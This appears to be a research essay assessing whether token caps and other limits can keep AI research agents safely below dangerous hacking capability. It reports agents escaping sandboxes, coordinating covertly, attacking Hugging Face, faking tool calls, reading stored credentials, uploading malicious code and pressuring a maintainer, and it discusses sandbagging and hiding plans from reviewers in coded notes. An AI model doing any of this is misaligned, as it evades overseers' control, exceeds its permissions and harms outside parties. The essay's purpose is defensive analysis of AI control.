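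Time horizons depend on estimates of how long tasks take people, and those estimates can be far off. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data on software tasks and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and underestimating them is the dangerous error for a developer trying to stay under a ceiling.

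The error may be smaller or larger on AISI's hacking tasks than on METR's software tasks, but a factor of 2.3 is a reasonable starting point. To allow for an error of that size, a developer with a two-hour ceiling should aim for a measured horizon of 52 minutes. For the first model in the table, this lowers the cap from nearly 16 million tokens to just under 4 million. The margin is much larger in tokens than in hours because the horizon changes slowly with the token budget. If useful research needs 5 million tokens per task, the margin rules out every useful setting that the two-hour ceiling would otherwise have allowed.

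The longest tasks add further uncertainty. The suite in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. AISI has also published two estimates of the human time for The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The first was roughly 20 hours and the second was 14.

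An 80% success rate is also the wrong one for a danger threshold. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon at 80% success, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It would succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks and 5% of the time on tasks of about 150 hours, which is nearly four working weeks. A token cap would probably make success fall faster on tasks too long to fit within it. But AISI says its tasks are not long enough to show how sharply reliability declines, which a developer would need to know.

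Extrapolating success rates to smaller budgets doesn't solve the problem either. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 points per doubling, and extending the trend to smaller budgets gives a success rate of zero at just over 1 million tokens. The true rate there is probably not exactly zero, and the extrapolation can't show whether it is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

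Testing directly for such small chances takes a great many attempts. If a model fails n times in a row and n is large, the developer can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below roughly 3/n. The limit derived earlier for ten attempts at a catastrophe was one in 1,000, and ruling out a chance that high would take about 3,000 consecutive failures. For a thousand attempts, the limit was one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 failures. AISI paid around $10 per run on average with a 50-million-token limit, so the two tests would cost about $30,000 and $3 million per task, though a lower cap would make each run cheaper. AISI's cyber tests usually make five attempts per task, and five failures in a row would leave open a success rate as high as 45%.

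### Steps completed on simulated attacks

Scoring partial progress gives more information per run, since a model that stops at step 3 of an attack is further from success than one that stops at step 30. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used this approach on two simulated networks, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and one that required a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

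Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Newer models brought much larger gains. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly sixfold in eighteen months. A developer couldn't have cancelled that progress with a tenfold budget cut, because undoing even the largest gain from a tenfold increase would remove only about 37% of the steps.

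The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with an average of 9.8 at 10 million tokens. A larger token budget may explain part of the difference, but one successful run is enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer should therefore compare the danger threshold with the best runs, not the average.

On the industrial network, no run in that study got beyond three of the seven steps. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the whole industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the company attack in 6 of 10. An earlier checkpoint of the same model had done worse in AISI's tests. A setting therefore applies to a particular checkpoint, which the model's name alone doesn't identify.

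Mythos Preview also shows how quickly a cap can stop working. In the frontier column of the table, a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task holds the horizon to two hours. With that many tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite, so the cap plainly did not hold its horizon to two hours.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued and the power law with m = 0.60 held, a developer who always used the newest model would have to cut the cap nearly twentyfold each year to keep the same ceiling. The 16-million-token cap would fall to about 800,000 tokens after one year. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old model, but would give up whatever the new one could add to the research.

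AISI also found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The gap between what a model can do with the cap and without it is therefore growing, which makes a failure of the cap more serious. The trend is an average, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

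### When one limit offsets another

A token cap is right only for the tools and scaffold the developer used to measure the curve. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks, either by reasoning alone or by revising its work in response to feedback. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, feedback gave no advantage. With 5,000, the model solved 14 tasks with feedback and 11 without. With 20,000, it solved nearly all of them with feedback, but reasoning alone levelled off well below that. The sample is small and the model is old. Still, a developer who sets a cap for an agent without a code interpreter and later gives it one may lose much of the protection.

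Under a fixed time limit, switching to a faster scaffold can have much the same effect as allowing more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on a version of TerminalBench. OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex at the standard time limit. Extending the limit to as much as 32 times its standard length closed most of the gap, which suggests that Codex mainly made the models faster.

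A cap must also use the same token-counting method as the capability curve it is taken from. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached input, which is earlier text stored so that the model can reread it with less computation. According to the paper, leaving this text out would shift a capability curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. A cap taken from a curve that includes cached input is therefore too loose if the scaffold counts only uncached tokens.

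Testing every combination is impractical, since five settings for each of the four limits would give 625 combinations. A developer can avoid most of this work by fixing tools, memory and copies first, because these change in coarse steps, and then using the token budget for the final adjustment. If any of the first three changes later, the developer has to measure the curve again.

### Why a score is a lower bound

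A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do that task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded in a different test. McFadyen and colleagues list tight budgets, turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories among the reasons a model may appear to gain little from more compute.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do one part of AI research, writing tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. The model Kimi K3 averaged 0.184 when given 45 minutes and 0.541 when given 180. The extra time mainly helped it get the difficulty right. An agent can't tell how hard a draft task is just by thinking about it, so it has to run the other model on the draft and adjust. Someone who saw only the 45-minute result might have concluded that Kimi K3 was nearly useless for this work, or too weak at it to be a safety concern.

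Throttling removes one reason that tests can underestimate a model. Testers who want to know what a model could do for someone with unlimited money have to guess how large a compute budget is enough. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete new tasks. A developer who sets a hard cap on compute can test the model at that cap. The tests may still underestimate the model if they use a weaker scaffold than it will have in deployment, or too few attempts.

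The model may also underperform on purpose. Suppose its true horizon is four times the measured one at every budget. The cap of nearly 16 million tokens would then allow eight-hour tasks, and limiting the model to two-hour tasks would require a cap of about 1.5 million. A model could also hold back only at large budgets, in which case the curve would look flat and the developer might conclude that raising the cap was harmless. Testing a wider range of budgets or running more attempts would not reveal the problem if the model held back consistently.

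Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 that year in which another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. GPT-6 Astra can work through several steps without writing them down, which makes reviewing its written reasoning a weaker check because the reviewer can't see decisions made in those steps.

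Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges similar problems with the company's own assessments. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It adds that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case a curve from one model would be a poor guide to the next.

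### Judging that a model is not capable enough

A judgement that current models are safe can depend heavily on their limited capability. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that current methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

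METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

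A developer would have to make the same sort of judgements about a throttled model. Throttling could let the developer keep arguing that a model is safe because its capability is limited, even after the unthrottled model had become too capable for that argument. But the developer would still need measurements good enough to show that the limit was low enough. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If close study leaves doubt about which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer can't expect to set a token cap that keeps a model just below it.

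Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She also finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. A model's motives matter even when a developer relies on throttling, because choosing the cap depends on the model having tried its best in the tests. If the cap does keep the model too weak to cause a catastrophe, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would want to cause one.

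### Declaring budgets and testing at them

Current rules mostly judge a model by the compute used to train it. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which puts models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a special tier for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 used about 3.5 × 10^24, well below that threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with the help of long reasoning. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call and test for dangerous capabilities at the highest budget available in use. Signed technical specifications and logs would let an auditor check the declared figure. Developers of models with freely downloadable weights could only publish the information, because they would not control how other people ran the models.

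A budget for each call would reveal little about an agent, since one task can involve hundreds of calls, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. A more useful declaration would include the total budget for the whole task across all copies of the agent, which tokens count towards it, and the tools and memory available. AISI similarly asks evaluators to report the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time in each test, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget.

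Caparelli Piochi suggests adding the proposals as technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models are already expected to test them thoroughly enough to avoid understating what they can do, for example by adjusting inference compute and tools, and to guard against models deceiving their testers. The Code doesn't set a token budget.

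The highest budget a throttled research model uses is its cap. A test at the cap shows whether the setting is safe while the cap holds, but not how quickly danger would rise if the cap were too high or someone removed it. The developer should therefore also test at several times the cap, and a regulator would need both results.

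## Whether a setting holds in practice

Premise 3 is that a setting stays in force once a developer has chosen it. It could be false in three ways. The boundary around the model might fail, giving it tools or contacts that the developer never intended. The developer's records might miss some of the computation the model uses. Staff might also raise the limit because the work is going slowly. The incidents of 2026 provide plenty of evidence about boundaries, but much less about record-keeping or pressure on staff.

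### When isolation fails

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without access to the public internet, but neither limit held. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

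Besides undoing the ban on communication, the message board gave the agents a shared memory and let them get around the limits on how long each could work. One agent found another with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and gave it its notes so that it could take over. Some agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that might ruin their own attempts but would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have missed. A developer therefore can't treat limits on tokens, tools, memory and copies as four independent defences, because a single breach can weaken all of them.

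The warnings began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents started leaving notes for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided they didn't need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day.

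On 20 July, 12 days after that and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Several people had already noticed parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI then shut down the research model behind most of the activity. It restricted network access, added a second, independent layer of isolation, and added controls to stop a running job from changing its own network boundary. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of many more models in training and testing. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate.

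Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The activity in May started similarly, when the sandbox blocked one agent from getting internet files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet, and the agent began looking for a way out.

This is a serious problem for throttling, because withholding tools makes some tasks impossible. A research agent that needs a dataset missing from its stored copy of the web is in much the same position as the agent with the spreadsheet. The developer should give the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck, and should check that it isn't rewarded for getting around the limit. Some of OpenAI's training runs rewarded models for solving tasks in unintended ways, which may have taught them to look for more.

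Cutting a model's token budget may make the limits on its tools more secure, as well as reducing what it can do within them. OpenAI gave the ExploitGym agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its public products allow, and found that agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

### When a limit depends on the model's judgement

Claude models also broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but three of the incidents occurred because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Once the isolation had failed, only the models' own judgement could have kept them from doing harm. Anthropic found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic was most worried by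 a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository.

A fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it because the search left out a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The incident went undetected for at least six months. It too began with an impossible task. Infosecurity Magazine recounts that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised this, and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the test software prevented it from stopping, and the model then broke into somebody else's system.

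Anthropic's October report on unintended actions, which included the sensitive web form case, covered the company's everyday use of its models as well as its evaluations, so limits can evidently fail outside hacking tests too.

Anthropic says that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access for a cybersecurity test, with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. The test took place in July, and AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

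In Stix and colleagues' terms, the model had the affordance to contact the whole internet but permission to attack only a small part of it, and nothing enforced the permission. When AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This is strong evidence against relying on an instruction to keep a model within its limits, at least for that model. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

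### Detecting a breach and stopping it

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set itself time limits for responding to breaches. Under the rules that Fortune (2026) described in August, an automated monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run.

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

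Detection had therefore improved from days or weeks to minutes, but the response was still too slow. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the access, but the network restrictions had failed to prevent it. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system for other weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI then moved this training offline.

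In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a more reliable way to stop a model, using a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. That last feature matters because a broken shutdown system left the model running in September.

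An agent that writes 100 tokens per second could write 900,000 tokens in two and a half hours, but only 3,500 in 35 seconds. A thousand such agents running at once could still write 3.5 million tokens before the halt took effect, and a harmful command may need only a dozen. A fast stop is therefore much better at interrupting a long attack than at preventing a single bad action.

The 35 seconds are also counted from the decision to halt a job, not from the breach. If the monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert and staff take another 30 to decide, the halt itself is about 1% of the delay. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one important case. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A hard token cap likewise doesn't require anyone to judge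 whether the extra tokens looked suspicious.

### How often limits fail

These cases show that limits on advanced models have failed at two leading companies and at a government institute that specialises in testing them. It is much harder to say how often this happens.

The incident rates from Anthropic's searches would not apply to a throttled research assistant, which would have different tasks and different access. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no incidents beyond the four it already knew about, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which models were thought to have had internet access, while the second presumably included a vast number of transcripts in which a model had little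 opportunity to break into anything.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The list doesn't establish how often this happens, because there is no record of how many times agents could have done so and didn't, and companies may not have discovered or disclosed every case.

How models behave also depends heavily on the setup. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, adding the scaffold and instructions from one of those products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than a hundred. Failures can come in clusters, as in July, when one message board drew in more than a thousand agents. A developer who assumed that agents fail independently would have badly underestimated the chance of a large incident.

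For a safety case, the developer would need to run the planned research setup many times, try to break its limits, and record how often the attempts succeeded. The public incidents are a good guide to what to try.

### Counting what a model uses

A token limit can fail even if every boundary holds. In the July tests, an agent that handed its work to another didn't have to exceed its own budget, because the work continued under a second budget and nobody was adding the two together.

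A developer can reduce this problem by sending every call through a gateway, a server between the agents and the chips that run the model. Each call carries a key that identifies the user and the task. The gateway records both, along with the exact model version, the tokens read and written, and the chip time used. It can then enforce a hard cap on the whole task, including any helpers an agent starts. To catch handovers like the one in July, the gateway would also have to count separate attempts at the same problem together.

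The gateway can't count a model that someone runs without using it. The developer therefore also needs to compare its records with what the hardware could have done. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. If C chips are available for H hours, the records show L GPU-hours of use, and the chips were idle for I GPU-hours, then the unexplained use is

U = CH − L − I

For example, 1,000 chips provide 24,000 GPU-hours in a day. If the records account for 20,560 and the chips were idle for 2,000, the remaining 1,440, or 6%, are unexplained.

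*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a system for a whole company. It would log each job's GPU-hours, user, chip type and time. For most jobs that run a model, it would also log the model and the number of tokens processed. Logs of research jobs would link to any agents those jobs started. The company would convert usage on different chips to a common unit, then estimate how much computation went to customers, to making models more capable, and to other purposes. It might publish the results every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

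Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify that a company had slowed its AI development. They consider the basic version too weak, because a company under pressure could use outside computers or misclassify work that makes models more capable. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat.

An error of 6% might be acceptable for checking a slowdown, since an auditor could still tell whether a company had roughly kept a promise to cut capabilities research from two thirds of its computation to a fifth. Throttling requires much greater precision. At the speed assumed earlier for a downloaded model, the 1,440 unexplained GPU-hours in the example could produce about 1.3 billion tokens. That is more than 40 times the 30 million that models needed before any of them completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A more capable model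 would probably run more slowly, but even a tenth as many tokens would be enough for several attempts.

In other respects, accounting is easier for throttling. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their auditors would find it hard to draw a clear line between research that makes models more capable and other research. A token cap applies whatever the research is for. The developer can also concentrate on the few models that would be dangerous without limits, and store their weights only on machines that the gateway controls. There would then be far fewer chips to check than in a company-wide audit.

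The records also have to be out of the agents' reach. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes they found were small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts don't fully agree, but in either case a developer shouldn't rely on a count kept inside the agent's sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached far beyond their sandboxes and could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If the software that enforces a token cap uses the same passwords as everything else, an agent that breaks in might be able to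 raise its own cap.

### Who can raise the limit

People can change a token cap far more easily than an agent can break out of a sandbox. Suppose a research team's agent keeps running out of tokens just before it finishes, so the team asks for 25% more. The request is reasonable, and the increase is too small to look dangerous. Five such increases roughly triple the cap. With the exponent of 0.60 from the earlier worked example, this nearly doubles the length of the longest hacking task that the agent can reliably complete, possibly without anyone having decided that this was safe.

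There is little public evidence about how often developers loosen limits because of commercial pressure. The events before the Hugging Face attack show that staff may also continue risky work when a warning seems manageable. On 27 June, staff let the test continue, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. Neither decision was necessarily a response to commercial pressure, since people who thought they understood the problem could have made the same choices without a deadline.

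OpenAI has also accepted long interruptions, pausing some training for two weeks in August and stopping most work with its strongest models for 11 days after the September breach. Both pauses followed obvious failures, one of which had become a public scandal. When a token cap works, no such failure occurs. Staff see only the work the cap prevents, which gives them a constant reason to raise it, and they rarely get a new reason to keep it.

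Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments set a maximum level of risk for AI companies and that outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it. The proposal would let the US government raise the maximum if China speeds up its AI development. It also predicts that companies will press the assessors to conclude that their AIs are safe, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. If people whose main concern is preventing a catastrophe would loosen a limit when a rival speeds up, a company with shareholders would probably consider it too.

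Who approves an increase therefore matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for advanced models. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leadership knows the most about the company's situation, but it also bears much of the loss from any delay. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is a voluntary commitment, although EU law requires leading AI developers to have some policy of this kind.

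OpenAI has since added more reviews. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by staff and release to customers) and requires a review before the model moves from one to the next.

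Reviews between stages might miss a gradual increase in a token cap, because the model would stay in the same stage throughout. A developer who relies on throttling needs a separate rule for changes to the limits. Anyone on the team could lower a cap, but raising it would require new tests at the higher setting and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the research. Approval could also expire after a month, returning the cap to its old level unless someone made the case again. These rules would be a nuisance for urgent work, but without them a safe cap would depend on every member of the team resisting the temptation to raise it.

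Publishing the cap would give outsiders a chance to notice changes. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures where false reporting is punished, such as in their financial disclosures. They expect this to lead to more internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure the figures were true. Companies could publish the token cap on each research model in the same way, along with the date the cap was last raised and the name of the person who approved the increase.

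## Whether throttling reduces danger more than usefulness

Premise 4 is that limits are selective, meaning they reduce danger more than usefulness. Even a limit that nobody can get around is pointless if it stops the research along with the danger. The case for throttling depends most on this premise, because a developer who only wanted a less capable model could use an older one.

### A ratio for selectivity

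Let D be the chance that a model completes a dangerous plan, and U the share of its research tasks that it completes. A limit changes these from D₀ and U₀ to D₁ and U₁. Its selectivity is

S = (D₀ / D₁) / (U₀ / U₁)

which is the factor by which danger falls, divided by the factor by which usefulness falls. Suppose that an unthrottled model completes 80% of its research tasks and would succeed at a dangerous plan 40% of the time. The table shows three invented limits on it.

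| Invented limit | Research success | Success at the dangerous plan | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller token budget that halves both | 80% → 40% | 40% → 20% | 1 |
| No network connection | 80% → 60% | 40% → 2% | 15 |
| No chips for experiments | 80% → 10% | 40% → 20% | 0.25 |

Cutting the network connection is the only one of these limits that reduces danger more than usefulness, but it still isn't enough. If a model might make ten attempts at a catastrophe, its chance of success per attempt has to be below about 1 in 1,000, so danger has to fall by a factor of 400. To also keep half of the research, a developer needs a selectivity of at least 200. With a selectivity of 1, a model under a limit strict enough to be safe would complete only 0.2% of its research tasks.

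D also has to cover every route to a catastrophe, including talking an employee into running the model's code.

### Token caps and long projects

No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 16 million would therefore have prevented every completed attack. The same cap would have barely reduced performance on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, where McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The cap therefore appears to limit the dangerous task far more than the useful one.

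The comparison is misleading because most of the repairs that models could do took far fewer tokens than the attack. A token cap stops long tasks but not short ones, whatever their purpose. If research needs about as many tokens per hour of human work as hacking does, any cap that stops a model from completing, in a single run, an attack that would take a person 20 hours also stops research projects longer than that. The agent could still debug an experiment or check a proof, but it couldn't carry out a project that takes a person a month.

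Research may not follow the same relation. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for models to train, and an agent needn't use any tokens while it waits. If half of a project's hours are spent waiting, a cap barely low enough to stop a 20-hour attack would allow research projects of nearly 40 hours. But research also has more dead ends than most software work, and exploring them uses tokens.

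AISI's figure of 30 million was the smallest budget known to suffice when it was published, so later models can only lower it. The budget needed may also fall faster for hacking than for research. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens successive models used on tasks they could solve. On a logarithmic scale, token use fell more than three times as steeply for hacking challenges as for TerminalBench, and more than six times as steeply as for SWE-Bench Pro. They found no significant decline on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, though they had only twelve FrontierMath problems. If alignment research resembles mathematics more than hacking, each model upgrade will make a fixed cap less able to block hacking while allowing research.

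### An intrusion for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

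*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A well-paid researcher earns roughly $168 an hour, so a budget large enough for a substantial piece of research would usually also cover an intrusion like this one. A spending cap would have to be below $50 per task to stop the fastest run. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as costs fall. The median cost fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes the general point that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

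Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

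A research assistant would also have some of these advantages. An agent that works inside a laboratory's network already has access to it, and OpenAI ran its July hacking tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. The lack of a security team matters more, because a model that needs 15 hours to break in gives defenders 15 hours to notice. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes.

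### Whether one intrusion is enough

Causing a catastrophe may take far more than breaking into one company. The attacker might have to stay hidden for weeks, take over other systems and keep control of them once people start to respond. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that evasion scores barely rose, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, while scores on simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%.

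If a catastrophe needs many steps, even a limit that affects every task equally can be selective. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the unthrottled model completes each one 80% of the time, so it completes the whole plan 11% of the time. A cap that lowers success to 50% on every task, including research, reduces success at the whole plan to 0.1%. Success at research falls by a factor of 1.6 and danger by a factor of about 110, so S is nearly 70.

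This calculation treats research as separate tasks and the attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. That is partly fair, because a researcher can help an agent that gets stuck on an experiment, while a model with a covert plan has to work alone. But the model may be able to retry a failed step without anyone noticing. With three tries at each step, the capped model would complete the whole plan 26% of the time.

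The length of a plan gives similar protection, but how much is hard to say. Suppose that causing a catastrophe would take a person 1,000 hours, and a developer wants the model's chance of succeeding to be below 1 in 1,000. If the model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, its 80% time horizon can be no longer than about 15 minutes. If the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, the horizon can be about 16 hours, and if they fall to an eighth, about 63 hours. The same safety target could therefore allow more than a working week of research at a time or almost none, and AISI's hacking tasks are too short to show how fast the odds fall on tasks this long.

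### Splitting research into reviewed pieces

A developer can divide a 200-hour research project into 20 pieces of about ten hours and give each piece to a fresh session with its own token cap. Only material that a reviewer has read passes to the next session. Handovers lose information, but splitting may hinder a covert plan much more than an honest project.

A model working on an honest project can write its plan openly in the notes, where the reviewer expects to find it. A model with a covert plan has to hide it in the notes, store it somewhere the reviewer doesn't look, or come up with it again in each new session. Suppose that at each of the 19 handovers, the reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly holding up honest work and an 80% chance of missing a hidden plan. The honest project then gets through without interruption 68% of the time, and the hidden plan gets through 1.4% of the time,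 so even this weak reviewer gives a selectivity of about 47. The true figure would be higher, because an honest project held up by mistake is only delayed.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer has a fresh chance of noticing the plan at each handover. If the model has found a code that the reviewer can't recognise, the plan may pass the nineteenth handover as easily as the first. Using different reviewers would help. Having someone rewrite the notes in their own words would also help, because it would destroy many kinds of hidden message.

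An attack can leave progress outside the notes, so reviewing them may not be enough. A session that breaks into a machine may leave a way back in, which a later session could find even if it remembered nothing. The developer should therefore rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy between pieces of work. Sessions must also have no way to communicate except through the notes, or they could hand work to one another as OpenAI's agents did in July.

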